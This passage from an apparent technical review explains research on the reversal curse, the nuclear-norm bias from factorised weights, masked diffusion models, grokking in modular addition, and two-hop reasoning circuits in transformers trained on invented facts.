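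The bias arises because training adjusts two matrices whose product is W. For a given W, the smallest possible value of half the sum of the two matrices' squared entries is the nuclear norm of W. Keeping the two matrices small therefore keeps the nuclear norm of W small.

Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had proved this result in *Generalization or Hallucination?* and tested its effect. They trained one-layer models on facts about where people live and what language they speak. The training data gave both facts for some people and only the city for the rest, and the test asked for the missing languages. A model with separate output and value matrices got them right. When the two were merged into one matrix, the model could still represent exactly the same functions and fitted the training data equally well, but it learned nothing about the missing languages. In the merged model, gradient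 descent favours a small Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of squared entries), which is smallest when the entries that no example needs are zero. Zhu and colleagues had merged these matrices, as theorists often do to simplify the algebra, so part of their negative result may come from that choice.

### Adding statements that say nothing new

Ma and colleagues prove two theorems that hold for two or more couples. In the first, training only in the forward direction leaves the right husband with a margin of zero over the others. The second adds identity statements, such as "Tom is Tom" and "Mary is Mary", for everyone in the training data. Another group had introduced these statements earlier to help with two-step questions. They contain no information about who married whom, but adding them gives the right husband a positive margin over every other name.

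The effect is easiest to see with one couple. Let the rows of W stand for the answers Tom and Mary, and the columns for the same two names in the prompt. The forward fact needs a positive entry in Mary's row and Tom's column. The reverse would need one in Tom's row and Mary's column; call it x. Identity statements need positive entries on the diagonal. Setting each required entry to 1 gives

with identity statements: W = [[1, x], [1, 1]]

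without them: W = [[0, x], [1, 0]].

The squared nuclear norm of a two-by-two matrix is the sum of its squared entries plus twice the absolute value of its determinant. The first matrix therefore has norm √(3 + x² + 2|1 − x|), and the second has norm 1 + |x|.

| x | Nuclear norm, with identity statements | Frobenius norm, with identity statements | Nuclear norm, without |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.236 | 1.732 | 1 |
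| 0.5 | 2.062 | 1.803 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 1.5 | 2.5 | 2.291 | 2.5 |

With identity statements, the norm is lowest at x = 1, so filling in the reverse gives a lower norm than leaving it blank. There, both columns of the matrix are the same, so one pattern describes both. Without identity statements, any nonzero x increases the norm, so x stays at 0. If the bias were towards a small Frobenius norm, x would stay at 0 even with identity statements, which is why the merged model could not benefit.

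This calculation leaves out the other people and the relation terms, but it resembles the real proof, where the same square root appears N − 1 times in the nuclear norm for N couples. The theorems assume that the minimisation problem has only one solution. They also build on a result that guarantees only that training approaches a stationary point of the problem, which need not be the minimum. In an experiment with ten couples, however, the trained weights had the predicted pattern and the model answered all the reverse questions.

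### What the opposite embeddings build in

At x = 1, the matrix for the couple supports Tom and Mary equally, whichever of them is in the prompt. It encodes that they are a couple but not which of them is the wife, so the choice between them depends on the relation. Ma and colleagues assume that the vector for "husband" is exactly minus the vector for "wife" and that the vector for the identity relation is zero, and much of their argument depends on this assumption.

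In the proof, "Tom is Tom" requires Tom to score at least 1 above Mary when Tom is in the prompt. This leaves out a factor of one half that applies to everything. "Tom's wife is Mary" requires Mary to score at least 1 above Tom, even though Tom's name contributes the same as before. The word "wife" must therefore contribute at least 2 in Mary's favour, and in the solution it favours every wife over every husband by the same amount. Because "husband" is the negative of "wife", it contributes at least 2 in favour of the husbands, although no training sentence contained it. "Mary is Mary" requires Mary to score at least 1 above Tom when Mary is in the prompt. If her lead is exactly 1, "Mary's husband" puts Tom ahead by at least 1.

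Suppose instead that the vector for "husband" were unrelated to the one for "wife". No training example would involve it, and the solution with the smallest norm could leave its contribution at zero. The model would then treat "Mary's husband" like the identity prompt and answer "Mary". Tom would still rank above the other men, so the model would still link the partners, but it would not have learned that "husband" refers to Tom rather than Mary.

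Ma and colleagues defend the assumption by pointing to word vectors, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen", and regard the assumption as an idealised version of what a model learns in pretraining. That is plausible for common relations such as marriage. But the theorem then assumes what the model is supposed to learn from two-direction pairs in a held-out-reverse test, namely that "husband" is the inverse of "wife".

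Neither theory covers that test for a model that has separate matrices and reads the relation. Zhu and colleagues include two-direction pairs but merge the matrices, and the theorems of Ma and colleagues include no such pairs. The calculation for one couple suggests that other people's marriages wouldn't help, because they don't make it any easier to fill in Mary's link to Tom. In the city example, one person's facts helped with another's because several people shared a city, whereas each name here belongs to a single couple. This is only a conjecture, and it concerns one-layer networks. Deeper networks can look up a fact and then transform it, which none of these models can do.

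### Identity statements in a pretrained model

Ma and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B, a small pretrained model, on 100 couples made by pairing real first names at random. Put in terms of Tom and Mary, the training questions and answers amounted to these:

- The name of Tom's wife is Mary (repeated six times).
- The husband of Tom's wife is Tom.
- The name of Mary is Mary.

The model then had to complete "The husband of Mary is". It got about 50% right, compared with almost none after training on forward facts alone. The result for parents and children was similar.

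The wording of the second sentence turned out to be essential, even though it looks like a roundabout way to write "Tom is Tom". With "The name of Tom is Tom" in its place, the model never learned to reverse, and in about 60% of cases it repeated the name in the question. Ma and colleagues explain why the longer version works by comparing it to the city-and-language task. "Tom's wife" counts as a person with two known properties, the name Mary and the husband Tom. "Mary" also has the name Mary, so the model can transfer the husband from "Tom's wife" to "Mary", much as it infers that a resident of Paris speaks French.

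The two wordings are equivalent in the theory, so the failure of the plain one shows that the one-layer model leaves out something that matters in Llama. The longer sentence also contains more information than "Tom is Tom". It includes both relation words, and so shows the model, for each couple, that "husband" is the inverse of "wife". The 50% result is notable because the sentence never trains the model to produce "Tom" from "Mary", but it may be partly due to this information about the relations.

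Accuracy fell from close to 100% when the "names" were single-token numbers to about 50% for names of two tokens and 10% for names of three. The theory does not account for this drop because it assumes that every name is a single token.

Reversal accuracy also depended on weight decay. It was 12% with a decay of 0.15, 55% at 0.30 and 33% at 0.45. Kobayashi, Akram and von Oswald (2024), in *Weight decay induces low-rank attention layers*, give a reason to expect some benefit. When a network multiplies two matrices together, decay on each of them pushes the product towards low rank, meaning fewer independent patterns, as the nuclear-norm bias does. They also found that this can make language models worse overall. The usual setting may be too weak to have much effect, since *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) reports that a decay of 0.1 in pretraining leaves the attention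 matrices close to full rank. Weight decay also helped networks grok arithmetic, but the resemblance is only suggestive because the reversal result comes from a single small model and a particular set of prompts.

A bias that leads a model to infer unstated facts will also lead it to infer false ones. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned five pretrained models on facts about invented people. Some facts followed a real pattern (city and language), and others followed an arbitrary one (such as country and programming language). The models extended both patterns to new people. Llama-3 8B always ranked the right language first, and it ranked the programming language that fit the arbitrary pattern, on average, less than one place below first among ten candidates. The models learned these associations from as few as four examples each. So if a model reverses facts through this bias, it is associating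 things that occurred together, and it might do the same with relations that have no valid inverse.

### Why masked diffusion models do better

A masked diffusion model learns to restore randomly hidden tokens, and it writes text by starting from hidden tokens and filling them in over several rounds. Each position can attend to the whole text, including what comes after it. These models show the reversal curse much less, and the usual explanation is the training objective, which makes the model predict Tom from Mary when "Tom" is hidden in "Tom's wife is Mary".

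Jeon, Shin and colleagues argue in *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* that this explanation is incomplete. The hidden name comes before "Mary" in the training sentence but after "Mary" in "Mary's husband is". A model could learn to recover "Tom" in the first position and still fail in the second.

For a one-layer model, they write the support that Mary at position j gives to Tom at a hidden position i as a product,

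α_ij × Y(Tom, Mary).

The first factor is the attention from i to j, which depends on the positions. The second, Y(Tom, Mary), is a stored weight from Mary to Tom. Many current models use relative position encodings, which affect how much one token attends to another but not the content passed between them. In these models, Y(Tom, Mary) is the same wherever the two names appear. If the hidden position attends to Mary, training on the hidden "Tom" raises this weight, and the model can use it to answer the reversed question.

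How closely the attention scores in the two arrangements correlate depends on the position encoding. ALiBi, one of the relative encodings, adds a fixed amount to each score according to distance, so the scores in the two arrangements are perfectly correlated across different contents. RoPE, the most common relative encoding, rotates the vectors by an angle that depends on distance. Jeon and colleagues prove a lower bound on the expected correlation for RoPE, and the bound stays above 0.33 for names up to 50 positions apart in the sizes they checked. The proof relies on an assumption about how the vectors vary, which they describe as a statistical idealisation. They also prove that, to first order, the part of a training step on the forward example that changes the stored weights from Mary lowers the loss on the reversed question.

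They tested the account by training masked models that differed only in position encoding. The data were ten-token sequences, each containing one pair of letters in a fixed order and filler. Accuracy on the forward order was at least 98% in every case. Accuracy on the reverse order was 11.5% with absolute encodings, 43.1% with RoPE and 99.8% with ALiBi. Absolute encodings mix position into the content that a token passes on. A left-to-right model of the same depth scored zero in reverse. The masked models all had the same objective, so the differences between them must come from the architecture.

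Architecture alone isn't enough for a model to learn the reverse direction either. The left-to-right models Llama-3.1 and Qwen2.5 also use RoPE, but after fine-tuning on forward facts from a set of relation triples, they answered fewer than 3% of the reverse questions correctly. LLaDA, a masked diffusion model of about the same size, answered 81.5% correctly. Jeon and colleagues attribute its advantage to the combination of random masking, attention in both directions, and content vectors that do not depend on position. The first two ensure that the model trains the weight from Mary to Tom, and the third lets it use that weight in a new position.

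In this account, the weight from Tom to Mary and the weight from Mary to Tom remain separate, and masked training trains both. This fits Coda-Forno and colleagues' finding that models trained this way seem to store the two directions as separate entries. The account also implies that a masked model can answer the reversed question without having learned that a relation has an inverse. The letter sequences contain no relation words. Jeon and colleagues state that their analysis does not address how a model learns what an inverse relation means, or when it will reverse a statement that shouldn't be reversed.

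Large diffusion models still show the reversal curse to some extent. *DiffER* (2026) attributes this partly to a lack of inverse relations in the training data and partly to masks that hide only part of a name. For example, when training hides "New" and leaves "York" visible, the model can restore "New" without using the rest of the sentence.

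## What grokking looks like inside networks that learn arithmetic

For addition, researchers have followed a network's whole change from storing answers to using a rule, and they know what the rule is. The theories of reversal don't describe this change. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible sums, and the network trained on 30% of them with strong weight decay. It fitted the training sums early, and its accuracy on the rest rose to almost 100% after about 10,000 steps.

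### Adding on a circle

On a clock face, adding 5 hours to 9 o'clock means turning the hand a bit further, and the wrap past 12 takes care of itself. The network adds in much the same way on a circle with 113 positions. It represents each number a by the cosine and sine of an angle wa, where w = 2πk/113 and the whole number k, called the frequency, sets how far round the circle each step of 1 goes. The attention and feed-forward steps then combine the two inputs in line with two identities from school trigonometry:

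cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

The output matrix scores every candidate answer c with a third identity:

cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b)) sin(wc).

This score reaches its maximum of 1 when c equals a + b, plus or minus a multiple of 113. The network computes the score for several frequencies and adds the results.

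A smaller modulus makes the numbers easier to follow. Modulo 7, the sum 5 + 4 is 2. With k = 1, the angle for 5 has cosine −0.223 and sine −0.975, and the angle for 4 has cosine −0.901 and sine −0.434. The first identity gives 0.201 − 0.423, or about −0.223, and the second gives 0.975. Those are the cosine and sine of the angle for 2. The candidates then score as follows:

| Candidate answer | Score with k = 1 | Score with k = 2 | Total |
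|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (correct) | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 or 3 | 0.623 | −0.223 | 0.401 |
| 0 or 4 | −0.223 | −0.901 | −1.123 |
| 5 or 6 | −0.901 | 0.623 | −0.277 |

One frequency is enough to give the right answer the highest score, but adding the second increases its lead from 0.377 to 1.599, because the waves all peak at the right answer and partly cancel elsewhere. The extra frequencies matter far more modulo 113, where any single frequency gives two wrong answers a score of 0.998, against 1 for the right answer. Nanda and colleagues' network used frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five have equal weight, the right answer scores 5 and the numbers on either side of it score about −1.97.

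The evidence for this algorithm is unusually strong. For each of 433 of the 512 units in the feed-forward layer, a single frequency explained more than 85% of the variation. When Nanda and colleagues removed any of the five frequencies from the network's output, the loss rose considerably. Keeping only those five lowered the loss by 70%, so the rest of the output was slightly hurting performance.

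Some networks solve the task somewhat differently. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reviews work in which different training settings led to different circuits, and networks without attention used far more frequencies than transformers.

### Progress that accuracy does not show

Knowing the final algorithm allowed Nanda and colleagues to look for it in earlier copies of the network. Their restricted loss keeps only the five key frequencies in the output and measures how well the network does with them alone. Their excluded loss removes those frequencies and measures how well the network does on its training sums without them. A memorised table should survive that removal, because it is spread over all frequencies. The two measures split training into three phases:

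| Phase | Steps | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | High | High | Falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | High | Starts to fall | Rises |
| Clean-up | 9,400 to 14,000 | Drops suddenly | Keeps falling | Levels off |

The ordinary curves are flat for about 8,000 steps in the middle of training. The network answers its training sums as well as before, but it gradually relies less on the memorised table and more on the waves. Test accuracy stays low, presumably because the table still adds large, arbitrary scores to sums it has never stored. It jumps when weight decay removes the table, after the network has already built the circuit for addition. In *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking*, Mehendale and Chopra (2026) found the same sequence in 29 transformers trained on arithmetic modulo 97. On average, the restricted loss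 was halfway down about 2,000 steps before test accuracy reached 95%, and the excluded loss was halfway up about 1,000 steps before.

A flat curve for held-out reverses could hide the same kind of progress. But both measures require knowing the frequencies the finished network uses, so researchers can compute them only after a network has succeeded. Nobody has identified a comparable circuit for reversal, so researchers can't look for one in a network that still fails. General warning signs don't work well either. Mehendale and Chopra tracked how wave-like the weights were. This property rose before grokking in nearly every transformer that grokked, but it also rose in all seven that never did.

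### Why weight decay favours the rule

Weight decay can remove the table only if the rule needs less weight than the table does. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) builds a theory on that comparison. It calls a circuit efficient if it produces large output scores from small weights. After a network has fitted its training data, larger weights still lower the loss, but weight decay shrinks them. The same amount of weight raises the scores more in a more efficient circuit, so training gradually moves weight into that circuit.

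In this theory, grokking occurs when the generalising circuit is more efficient than the memorising one but takes longer to learn. Varma and colleagues checked the logic in a simulation with two fixed tables of answers, one correct everywhere and one correct only on the training set. Gradient descent could adjust the strength of each table. When the generalising table was more efficient but slower to grow, test loss fell later than training loss. When they made that table less efficient, test loss never fell, and when both tables grew equally fast, test loss fell along with training loss.

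The theory also implies that a network needs a minimum amount of data to grok. The memorising circuit has to store the answer to each new training sum, so it needs more weight to keep its scores up. The addition circuit needs no change, because it already gives the right answer. The addition circuit is therefore more efficient than the memorising circuit only above some critical number of sums. Below that number, the network should not grok however long it trains. The critical number should not depend on the strength of the weight decay, because that does not change which circuit is more efficient.

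Varma and colleagues tested this on addition modulo 113. To measure memorising circuits alone, they trained networks on random answers, which can only be memorised. As the training set grew, these networks needed larger weights to produce the same scores. Networks that had learned the addition circuit from large training sets showed no such trend.

They then looked for two effects that nobody had reported. In the first, which they named ungrokking, a network trains on the whole table until it answers everything correctly, then trains further on only a small part of it. The theory predicts that the network will go back to memorising if that part is below the critical size. Accuracy on the removed sums fell to near zero when the remaining set was small enough, and the threshold was almost the same for every strength of weight decay. The further training contained nothing new or contradictory,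 so leaving examples out was enough to make the network lose the rule.

The second effect was partial grokking, in which accuracy rises late but stops short of 100% because the two circuits are about equally efficient. Varma and colleagues trained 200 networks on between 1,500 and 2,050 sums, about 12% to 16% of the table. At least six ended with middling accuracy, and in one example it was 83%. This is weaker support, because the theory allowed for partial grokking but did not require it, and Varma and colleagues suspect that many of these networks would have reached full accuracy with more training.

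According to the theory, the number of examples matters as much as the length of training. If something similar holds for reversal, even longer training might not have helped the GPT-2-style networks of Zhu and colleagues, which had only 140 couples in both directions to learn from.

### Tests of other causes

The main gap in the efficiency theory is that it relies on weight decay, which Power and colleagues did not use in their million-step run. Varma and colleagues guess that gradient descent tends towards efficient circuits even without weight decay, though less strongly. Nanda's networks, by contrast, never grokked without regularisation, meaning any method for reducing overfitting.

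A model simple enough to solve exactly shows another way for generalisation to come late. In the model that Gning and Dohmatob (2026), in *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon*, analyse, each example has a label y of +1 or −1, one core feature equal to εy, and many random features that have nothing to do with the label. The prediction is

f = uvx₁ + w·z,

where x₁ is the core feature, z holds the random ones, and u, v and w are trainable. The random features can fit much of the training set by chance, and their weights settle quickly. When ε is small, the core feature's contribution, θ = εuv, grows slowly, since u and v each grow in proportion to the other and both start small. Test accuracy rises only when θ outweighs the noise, and this can happen without weight decay.

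Adding weight decay of strength λ changes the value that θ finally reaches to

θ = max(0, 1 − λ/(εq)),

where q is roughly the share of the variation in the labels that the random features cannot fit. If λ is at least εq, the core feature drops out completely. In a simulation with 400 examples, 360 random features and ε = 0.01, a decay of just 0.001 was enough to prevent grokking. Weight decay can therefore speed up generalisation in one network and stop it in another, depending on how weak the useful signal is.

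Another possible cause of grokking is the overall size of the weights. *Omnigrok* attributes grokking to a mismatch in how training loss and test loss depend on this size. Training loss is low for any weights above a certain size, but test loss is low only within a middle range. A network with large weights can therefore fit its training data long before weight decay brings it into that range. Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*. When they let networks train freely on modular addition, the total size of the weights at the moment of grokking varied by only 1% to 2% across different amounts of training data. They then rescaled the weights after every step to hold them at ρ times that size. The networks still grokked, after a time proportional to e^(αρ), with α about 7.5. Holding the weights 10% above the usual size therefore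 roughly doubled the time to grok.

Weight size affected when these networks grokked, but no particular size was necessary. However, Truong and colleagues found that layer normalisation, a rescaling of internal states that most language models use, alters the effect, and the delay did not fully carry over to a task other than modular addition.

The previous section described a preference for matrices built from a few shared patterns, which in theory can help a model reverse facts. Networks that grok do end up with such matrices. Mehendale and Chopra asked whether this compression causes grokking. They measured it by effective rank,

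exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ),

where pᵢ is each singular value's share of the total. A matrix that stretches its inputs equally along ten directions and ignores all others has an effective rank of 10.

All 29 transformers that grokked in this study had fitted the training data by step 250, but they reached 95% test accuracy anywhere between step 6,500 and step 21,000. The effective rank of the matrix that feeds the feed-forward layer fell fastest about 900 steps after a network reached 95%, whether it grokked early or late. Seven networks that memorised the training data but never grokked compressed much less. *At-Grok Is Not Converged* (2026) reports a longer lag of about 20,000 steps in its own setting.

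Whether compression follows grokking depends on when grokking is taken to begin. Rank began to fall when test accuracy was already rising, on average 1,900 steps before accuracy reached 95%. Timing can't establish a cause, so Mehendale and Chopra imposed low rank from the start of training. They replaced a matrix with the product of two narrower ones, which limits its rank, and compared the result with a product wide enough to impose no limit.

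| Rank limit | Feed-forward input: runs that grokked | Mean step | Embedding: runs that grokked | Mean step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 of 5 | 14,100 | 5 of 5 | 18,050 |
| 32 | 5 of 5 | 14,350 | 1 of 5 | 15,750 |
| 24 | 4 of 5 | 16,312 | 4 of 5 | 16,312 |
| 16 | 3 of 5 | 16,417 | 0 of 5 | – |
| 8 | 1 of 5 | 12,500 | 0 of 5 | – |

The finished solution needs only about 13 directions in the feed-forward input and 8 in the embedding (the matrix that turns tokens into vectors), so most of these rank limits were high enough to allow it. Even so, limiting the feed-forward input either made no difference or delayed grokking and made it less reliable, and 15 of the 20 runs with a limited embedding failed. The results are noisy because each setting had only five runs, as the odd results for embedding limits of 32 and 24 show, but they don't support the idea that low rank makes grokking happen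 earlier. In a network without attention, directly penalizing the nuclear norm also delayed grokking, from about step 12,700 to step 16,200.

In the network without attention, writing a matrix as a product, without limiting its rank, made grokking seven to eight times faster. Comparing low-rank networks only with the ordinary network would therefore have made low rank appear to cause this speedup. A low-rank solution may also be easy to keep but hard to find, in which case limiting rank from the start is a poor test of what compression does later. So a low-rank matrix in a network that succeeds at reversal may be a by-product of learning the rule.

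### Operations that ignore order

Reversing a fact requires generalising across order. The closest parallel in the first grokking experiments is learning operations whose result stays the same when the inputs are swapped. Power and colleagues found that networks tended to need less data for x + y, xy, x² + y² and x² + xy + y² than for similar operations where order matters, such as x − y, x/y and x² + xy + y² + x. A network that has learned the answer to 3 + 5, and that order doesn't matter, can also answer 5 + 3.

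But the networks may not have learned this from the data. Power and colleagues point out that a transformer can easily represent a symmetric operation by ignoring the positions of its inputs. If so, the architecture supplied the symmetry, much as some position encodings helped masked diffusion models with reversed text. Training data can also supply it. *Acceleration of Grokking in Learning Arithmetic Operations via Kolmogorov-Arnold Representation* (2024) adds b + a to the training set for each a + b, the arithmetic counterpart of adding reversed facts, and reports faster grokking.

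In both cases, though, the two numbers swap places within the question and the answer stays the same. Reversing "Tom's wife is Mary" turns the answer into part of the question. The arithmetic equivalent would be to train a network on 5 + 4 = 2 modulo 7 and then ask which number gives 2 when added to 4. Each of Power's datasets contained a single operation, so the results don't show whether a network that has learned addition could answer that question.

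### What a rule can do for stored facts

A network that could turn addition into subtraction would still be computing its answers, but it would have to store which husband goes with which wife if the couples were paired at random. There are 1,000! ways to pair 1,000 husbands with 1,000 wives, so a random pairing takes about 8,500 bits to specify. A network that answers questions about all the couples must hold that information in its weights, and clean-up can't remove it. A rule for reversal could only change how the network uses the stored information, and perhaps let it store each couple once instead of twice.

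*The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks* (Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová, 2026) studies whether one network can learn a rule and also memorise arbitrary facts. It contrasts addition, which a network should learn as a rule, with the capital of France, which it probably has to memorise. In the paper's mathematical model, each example is a list of random numbers with a label of +1 or −1. A fixed linear rule sets the label for most examples, but a fraction ε of them, the "facts", have random labels. The network is not told which examples are facts. The paper measures memorisation by how many of the random labels the network recalls, and rule learning by how well it labels new examples.

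A linear classifier cannot do well on both. Regularisation moves it along a trade-off, with better recall at one end and better rule learning towards the middle. Networks with many more adjustable weights than examples can escape much of this. Farné and colleagues solved the case of a very wide network with a fixed random hidden layer and a trained output layer. Its behaviour depends on only two properties of the hidden units: a linear part, μ₁, which serves the rule, and a non-linear part, μ⋆, which gives the network room to store exceptions. For squared error the best balance is

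μ₁/μ⋆ = 1/√(π/(2(1−ε)²) − 1).

This balance is about 1.03 when 10% of the examples are facts and about 0.44 when half of them are, so the network needs relatively more storage when a larger share of the examples are facts. At this balance and with almost no regularisation, the network recalls every fact and also learns the rule as well as any network of this type can. In one case with 10% facts, its error on new examples was 20.8%, compared with the lowest possible error of 20.1%.

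If the linear part is larger than this, the network needs some regularisation to learn the rule equally well, and then it forgets some of the facts. Weight decay is useful for addition partly because it erases the memorised table. In a network that also has to store facts such as who married whom, weight decay could erase those too.

The formula applies to fixed hidden layers, but real networks train theirs too. Farné and colleagues ran an experiment with 6,144 photographs, including 1,228 of cars. The networks had to learn a rule for telling cats from dogs and memorise random labels for the cars. The researchers trained each network, froze everything except its output layer, and refitted that layer with different amounts of regularisation. With random, untrained features, the network that did best on new cats and dogs forgot the labels of a substantial share of the cars. With the features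 of a trained four-layer network, the one that did best still recalled every car's label. The researchers don't know how training produces such features, or whether depth is the reason.

Similar work exists on models closer to language. In *Bayes-Optimal Coexistence via Fact Localizability in Trainable-Feature Decoder-Only Transformers*, Saravanan derives a condition under which a simplified left-to-right transformer can memorise scattered facts exactly and still learn the rule as well as possible. *A mathematical theory of balancing relational generalization and memorization* studies a rule about relations that has a memorised exception.

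But in the rules-and-facts model the rule never acts on a fact. The network applies the rule to cats and dogs and recalls stored facts for cars, and no question requires both at once. A question about Mary's husband requires both, because the network has to apply the reversal rule to a couple it has stored. Farné and colleagues acknowledge that many tasks need this kind of interaction and leave it for later work. *Reason to Rote* (2025) offers some evidence that rules and memorised facts can interact inside one network. Its models had memorised wrong answers to some reasoning problems but still computed the rule's intermediate results for those problems, and their higher layers seemed to reuse these results to produce the memorised answer.

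## Circuits traced in transformers trained on invented facts

In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) studied a task that, like reversal, requires a network to apply a rule to facts it has memorised. The network had to combine two facts, such as that Tom's wife is Mary and that Mary was born in Leeds, to say where Tom's wife was born. They trained networks from scratch on invented facts and traced the circuit behind the answers at several points during grokking.

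### Questions that need two facts

The main dataset has 2,000 entities and 200 relations. Each entity is the subject of 20 facts with random relations and objects, which makes 40,000 atomic facts (those given outright in the training data). An inferred fact combines two atomic facts that share an entity. For example, if Tom's wife is Mary and Mary's birthplace is Leeds, the network receives the tokens "Tom", "wife" and "birthplace" and must predict "Leeds" without first writing "Mary". Mary is called the bridge entity because she links the two facts. The real data uses arbitrary symbols instead of names, with one token each.

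Wang and colleagues randomly assigned 38,000 of the atomic facts to an in-distribution set and the other 2,000 to an out-of-distribution set. They trained the network on every atomic fact and on inferred facts that combined only in-distribution facts. One test used new combinations of in-distribution facts, each of which had appeared in other combinations during training. The other used combinations of out-of-distribution facts, which had appeared only on their own. A network that could chain any two facts it had learned would pass both tests.

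The network was an eight-layer GPT-2-style transformer trained with a weight decay of 0.1. With 7.2 inferred facts for every in-distribution atomic fact, it fitted the training data after about 14,000 steps. Its accuracy on new in-distribution combinations had not exceeded 9.2% by then, but it kept rising and was almost perfect after about 50 times as many steps. Accuracy on out-of-distribution combinations stayed at zero, even when Wang and colleagues extended training to 2 million steps.

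Networks can therefore grok a rule that operates on memorised facts. But this network could not apply its rule to the out-of-distribution facts. It answered each one correctly on its own but failed every question that combined two of them.

Names that span several tokens caused trouble for some of the reversal methods described earlier, but they only slowed this network's learning. In a separate experiment, each entity had a first and a last name, and up to 40 entities shared each name. More sharing delayed success on in-distribution combinations but never prevented it.

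### Two lookups in sequence

To find the circuit, Wang and colleagues applied the logit lens and causal tracing to a network trained with nine inferred facts per in-distribution atomic fact. On 300 training questions, they swapped in states from versions of the same question with one token replaced, such as "wife" with "doctor", and counted how often the answer changed.

After grokking, the layers up to layer 5 look up Tom's wife, and the state at "wife" then encodes Mary. The state at "birthplace" still encodes only "birthplace", and changing "Tom" or "wife" does not affect it. The later layers combine the two states to look up Mary's birthplace and leave "Leeds" in the final state at "birthplace", where the network reads out its answer.

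The first lookup existed before grokking began. As soon as the network had fitted its training data, the logit lens decoded the layer-5 state at "wife" as Mary. But replacing that state had very little effect on the final answer, so the network was probably mapping the three tokens directly to a memorised answer. During grokking, replacing the state came to have a much larger effect, and "birthplace" became easier to read in the layer-5 state at its own position. Both changes suggest the network was gradually building the second lookup in its upper layers.

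Ye, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?*, explain why the bridge entity appears so early. A left-to-right transformer cannot use later tokens, so its state at "wife" is the same whether the question stops there or continues with "birthplace". Training on "Tom's wife is Mary" alone pushes that state towards Mary. In their networks, the logit lens recovered the right bridge entity for 92.1% of in-distribution facts during memorisation, long before the networks could use it to answer new questions, and for 99.9% at the end of training.

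### Counting what each circuit must store

Wang and colleagues explain the switch by circuit efficiency, the idea from the previous section that weight decay favours whichever circuit performs the task with less weight. They estimate how much weight a circuit needs by counting the facts it has to store.

A memorising circuit stores every atomic fact and every inferred fact in the training data. The inferred-to-atomic ratio φ is the number of inferred facts in training divided by the number of in-distribution atomic facts. With φ = 7.2 and 38,000 in-distribution atomic facts, there are 7.2 × 38,000 = 273,600 inferred facts. Adding all 40,000 atomic facts in training brings the total the memorising circuit stores to 313,600.

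The generalising circuit stores no inferred facts. It needs all 40,000 atomic facts in the lower layers for the first lookup, and the upper layers need a second copy of each fact that serves as the second fact in some training question. The total is at most 78,000 items, because the 2,000 out-of-distribution facts never serve as the second fact in training.

| φ | Inferred facts in training | Items to memorise | Items for the rule, at most | Memorising ÷ rule |
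|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.2 | 273,600 | 313,600 | 80,000 | 3.9 |
| 9.0 | 342,000 | 382,000 | 80,000 | 4.8 |
| 12.6 | 478,800 | 518,800 | 80,000 | 6.5 |
| 18.0 | 684,000 | 724,000 | 80,000 | 9.1 |

Adding inferred facts increases how much the network must store to memorise them, but the limit on how much it must store for the rule stays the same. The network should therefore switch to the rule sooner when φ is higher, and it did. With φ = 18, it reached 96.7% accuracy on new combinations before it had finished fitting the training data, with hardly any of the delay that defines grokking. Stronger weight decay also made the switch happen sooner, as the efficiency account predicts.

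The count is rough because it counts every item equally and leaves out the machinery that moves information between positions, which Wang and colleagues consider negligible when there are many facts. It also can't be used to predict how many training steps the switch will take.

### The mix of data and its size

Raising φ with a fixed number of entities also makes the training set larger, so the speed-up might have come from size alone. Wang and colleagues tested this by keeping φ at 9 and varying the number of entities. The gap between fitting the training questions and answering new ones, measured in passes through the data, hardly changed. They conclude that the mix of data decides whether and how fast a network groks, and that earlier work was wrong to emphasise a critical amount of data.

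The storage count leads to the same conclusion. For n atomic facts, of which 95% are in-distribution, the memorising circuit stores n(1 + 0.95φ) items and the generalising circuit at most 2n. The ratio between them is

(1 + 0.95φ) / 2,

which does not depend on n. Doubling the number of entities at φ = 7.2 gives 627,200 items against 160,000, and the ratio is still 3.9.

In modular addition, by contrast, extra sums make only memorising less efficient, which is why Varma and colleagues expected grokking to require a minimum amount of data. *When Data Falls Short* (2025) finds that transformers learning modular addition and subtraction grok when trained on 35% of the table but not on 25% or less. The threshold depends on the set-up, since some of Varma and colleagues' networks generalised at least partly from a smaller share.

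These results also conflict less than they seem to, because φ is tied to the share of possible questions in the training data. Each in-distribution fact leads to an entity with about 19 in-distribution facts of its own, so there are about 38,000 × 19 = 722,000 possible in-distribution combinations. Training with φ = 7.2 covers 38% of them, and φ = 18 covers 95%. Every entity has 20 facts however many entities there are, so keeping φ fixed also keeps this share fixed. The experiments show that the absolute number of examples matters little for this task, but they can't separate the effect of the ratio to atomic facts from the effect of covering more of the possible questions.

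### Why facts seen only alone don't combine

The circuit suggests why out-of-distribution combinations fail. The first lookup still works on them, and Wang and colleagues confirmed that the layer-5 states encode the right bridge entity and second relation. But the upper layers store only facts that served as the second fact in a training question, since storing the others there would not have helped the network fit the training data. If (Mary, birthplace, Leeds) is an out-of-distribution fact, it is stored in the lower layers but not in the upper layers, where the second lookup needs it.

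This explanation predicts that an out-of-distribution fact should work as the first of the two facts in a question but fail as the second. The original test could not check this, because both facts in each out-of-distribution question came from the out-of-distribution set. Ye and colleagues tested questions that mixed the two sets, using the same numbers of entities, relations and facts. After mastering in-distribution combinations, their network slowly learned to use an out-of-distribution fact in the first lookup, but never in the second. With three facts in a chain, it again succeeded only when the out-of-distribution fact came first.

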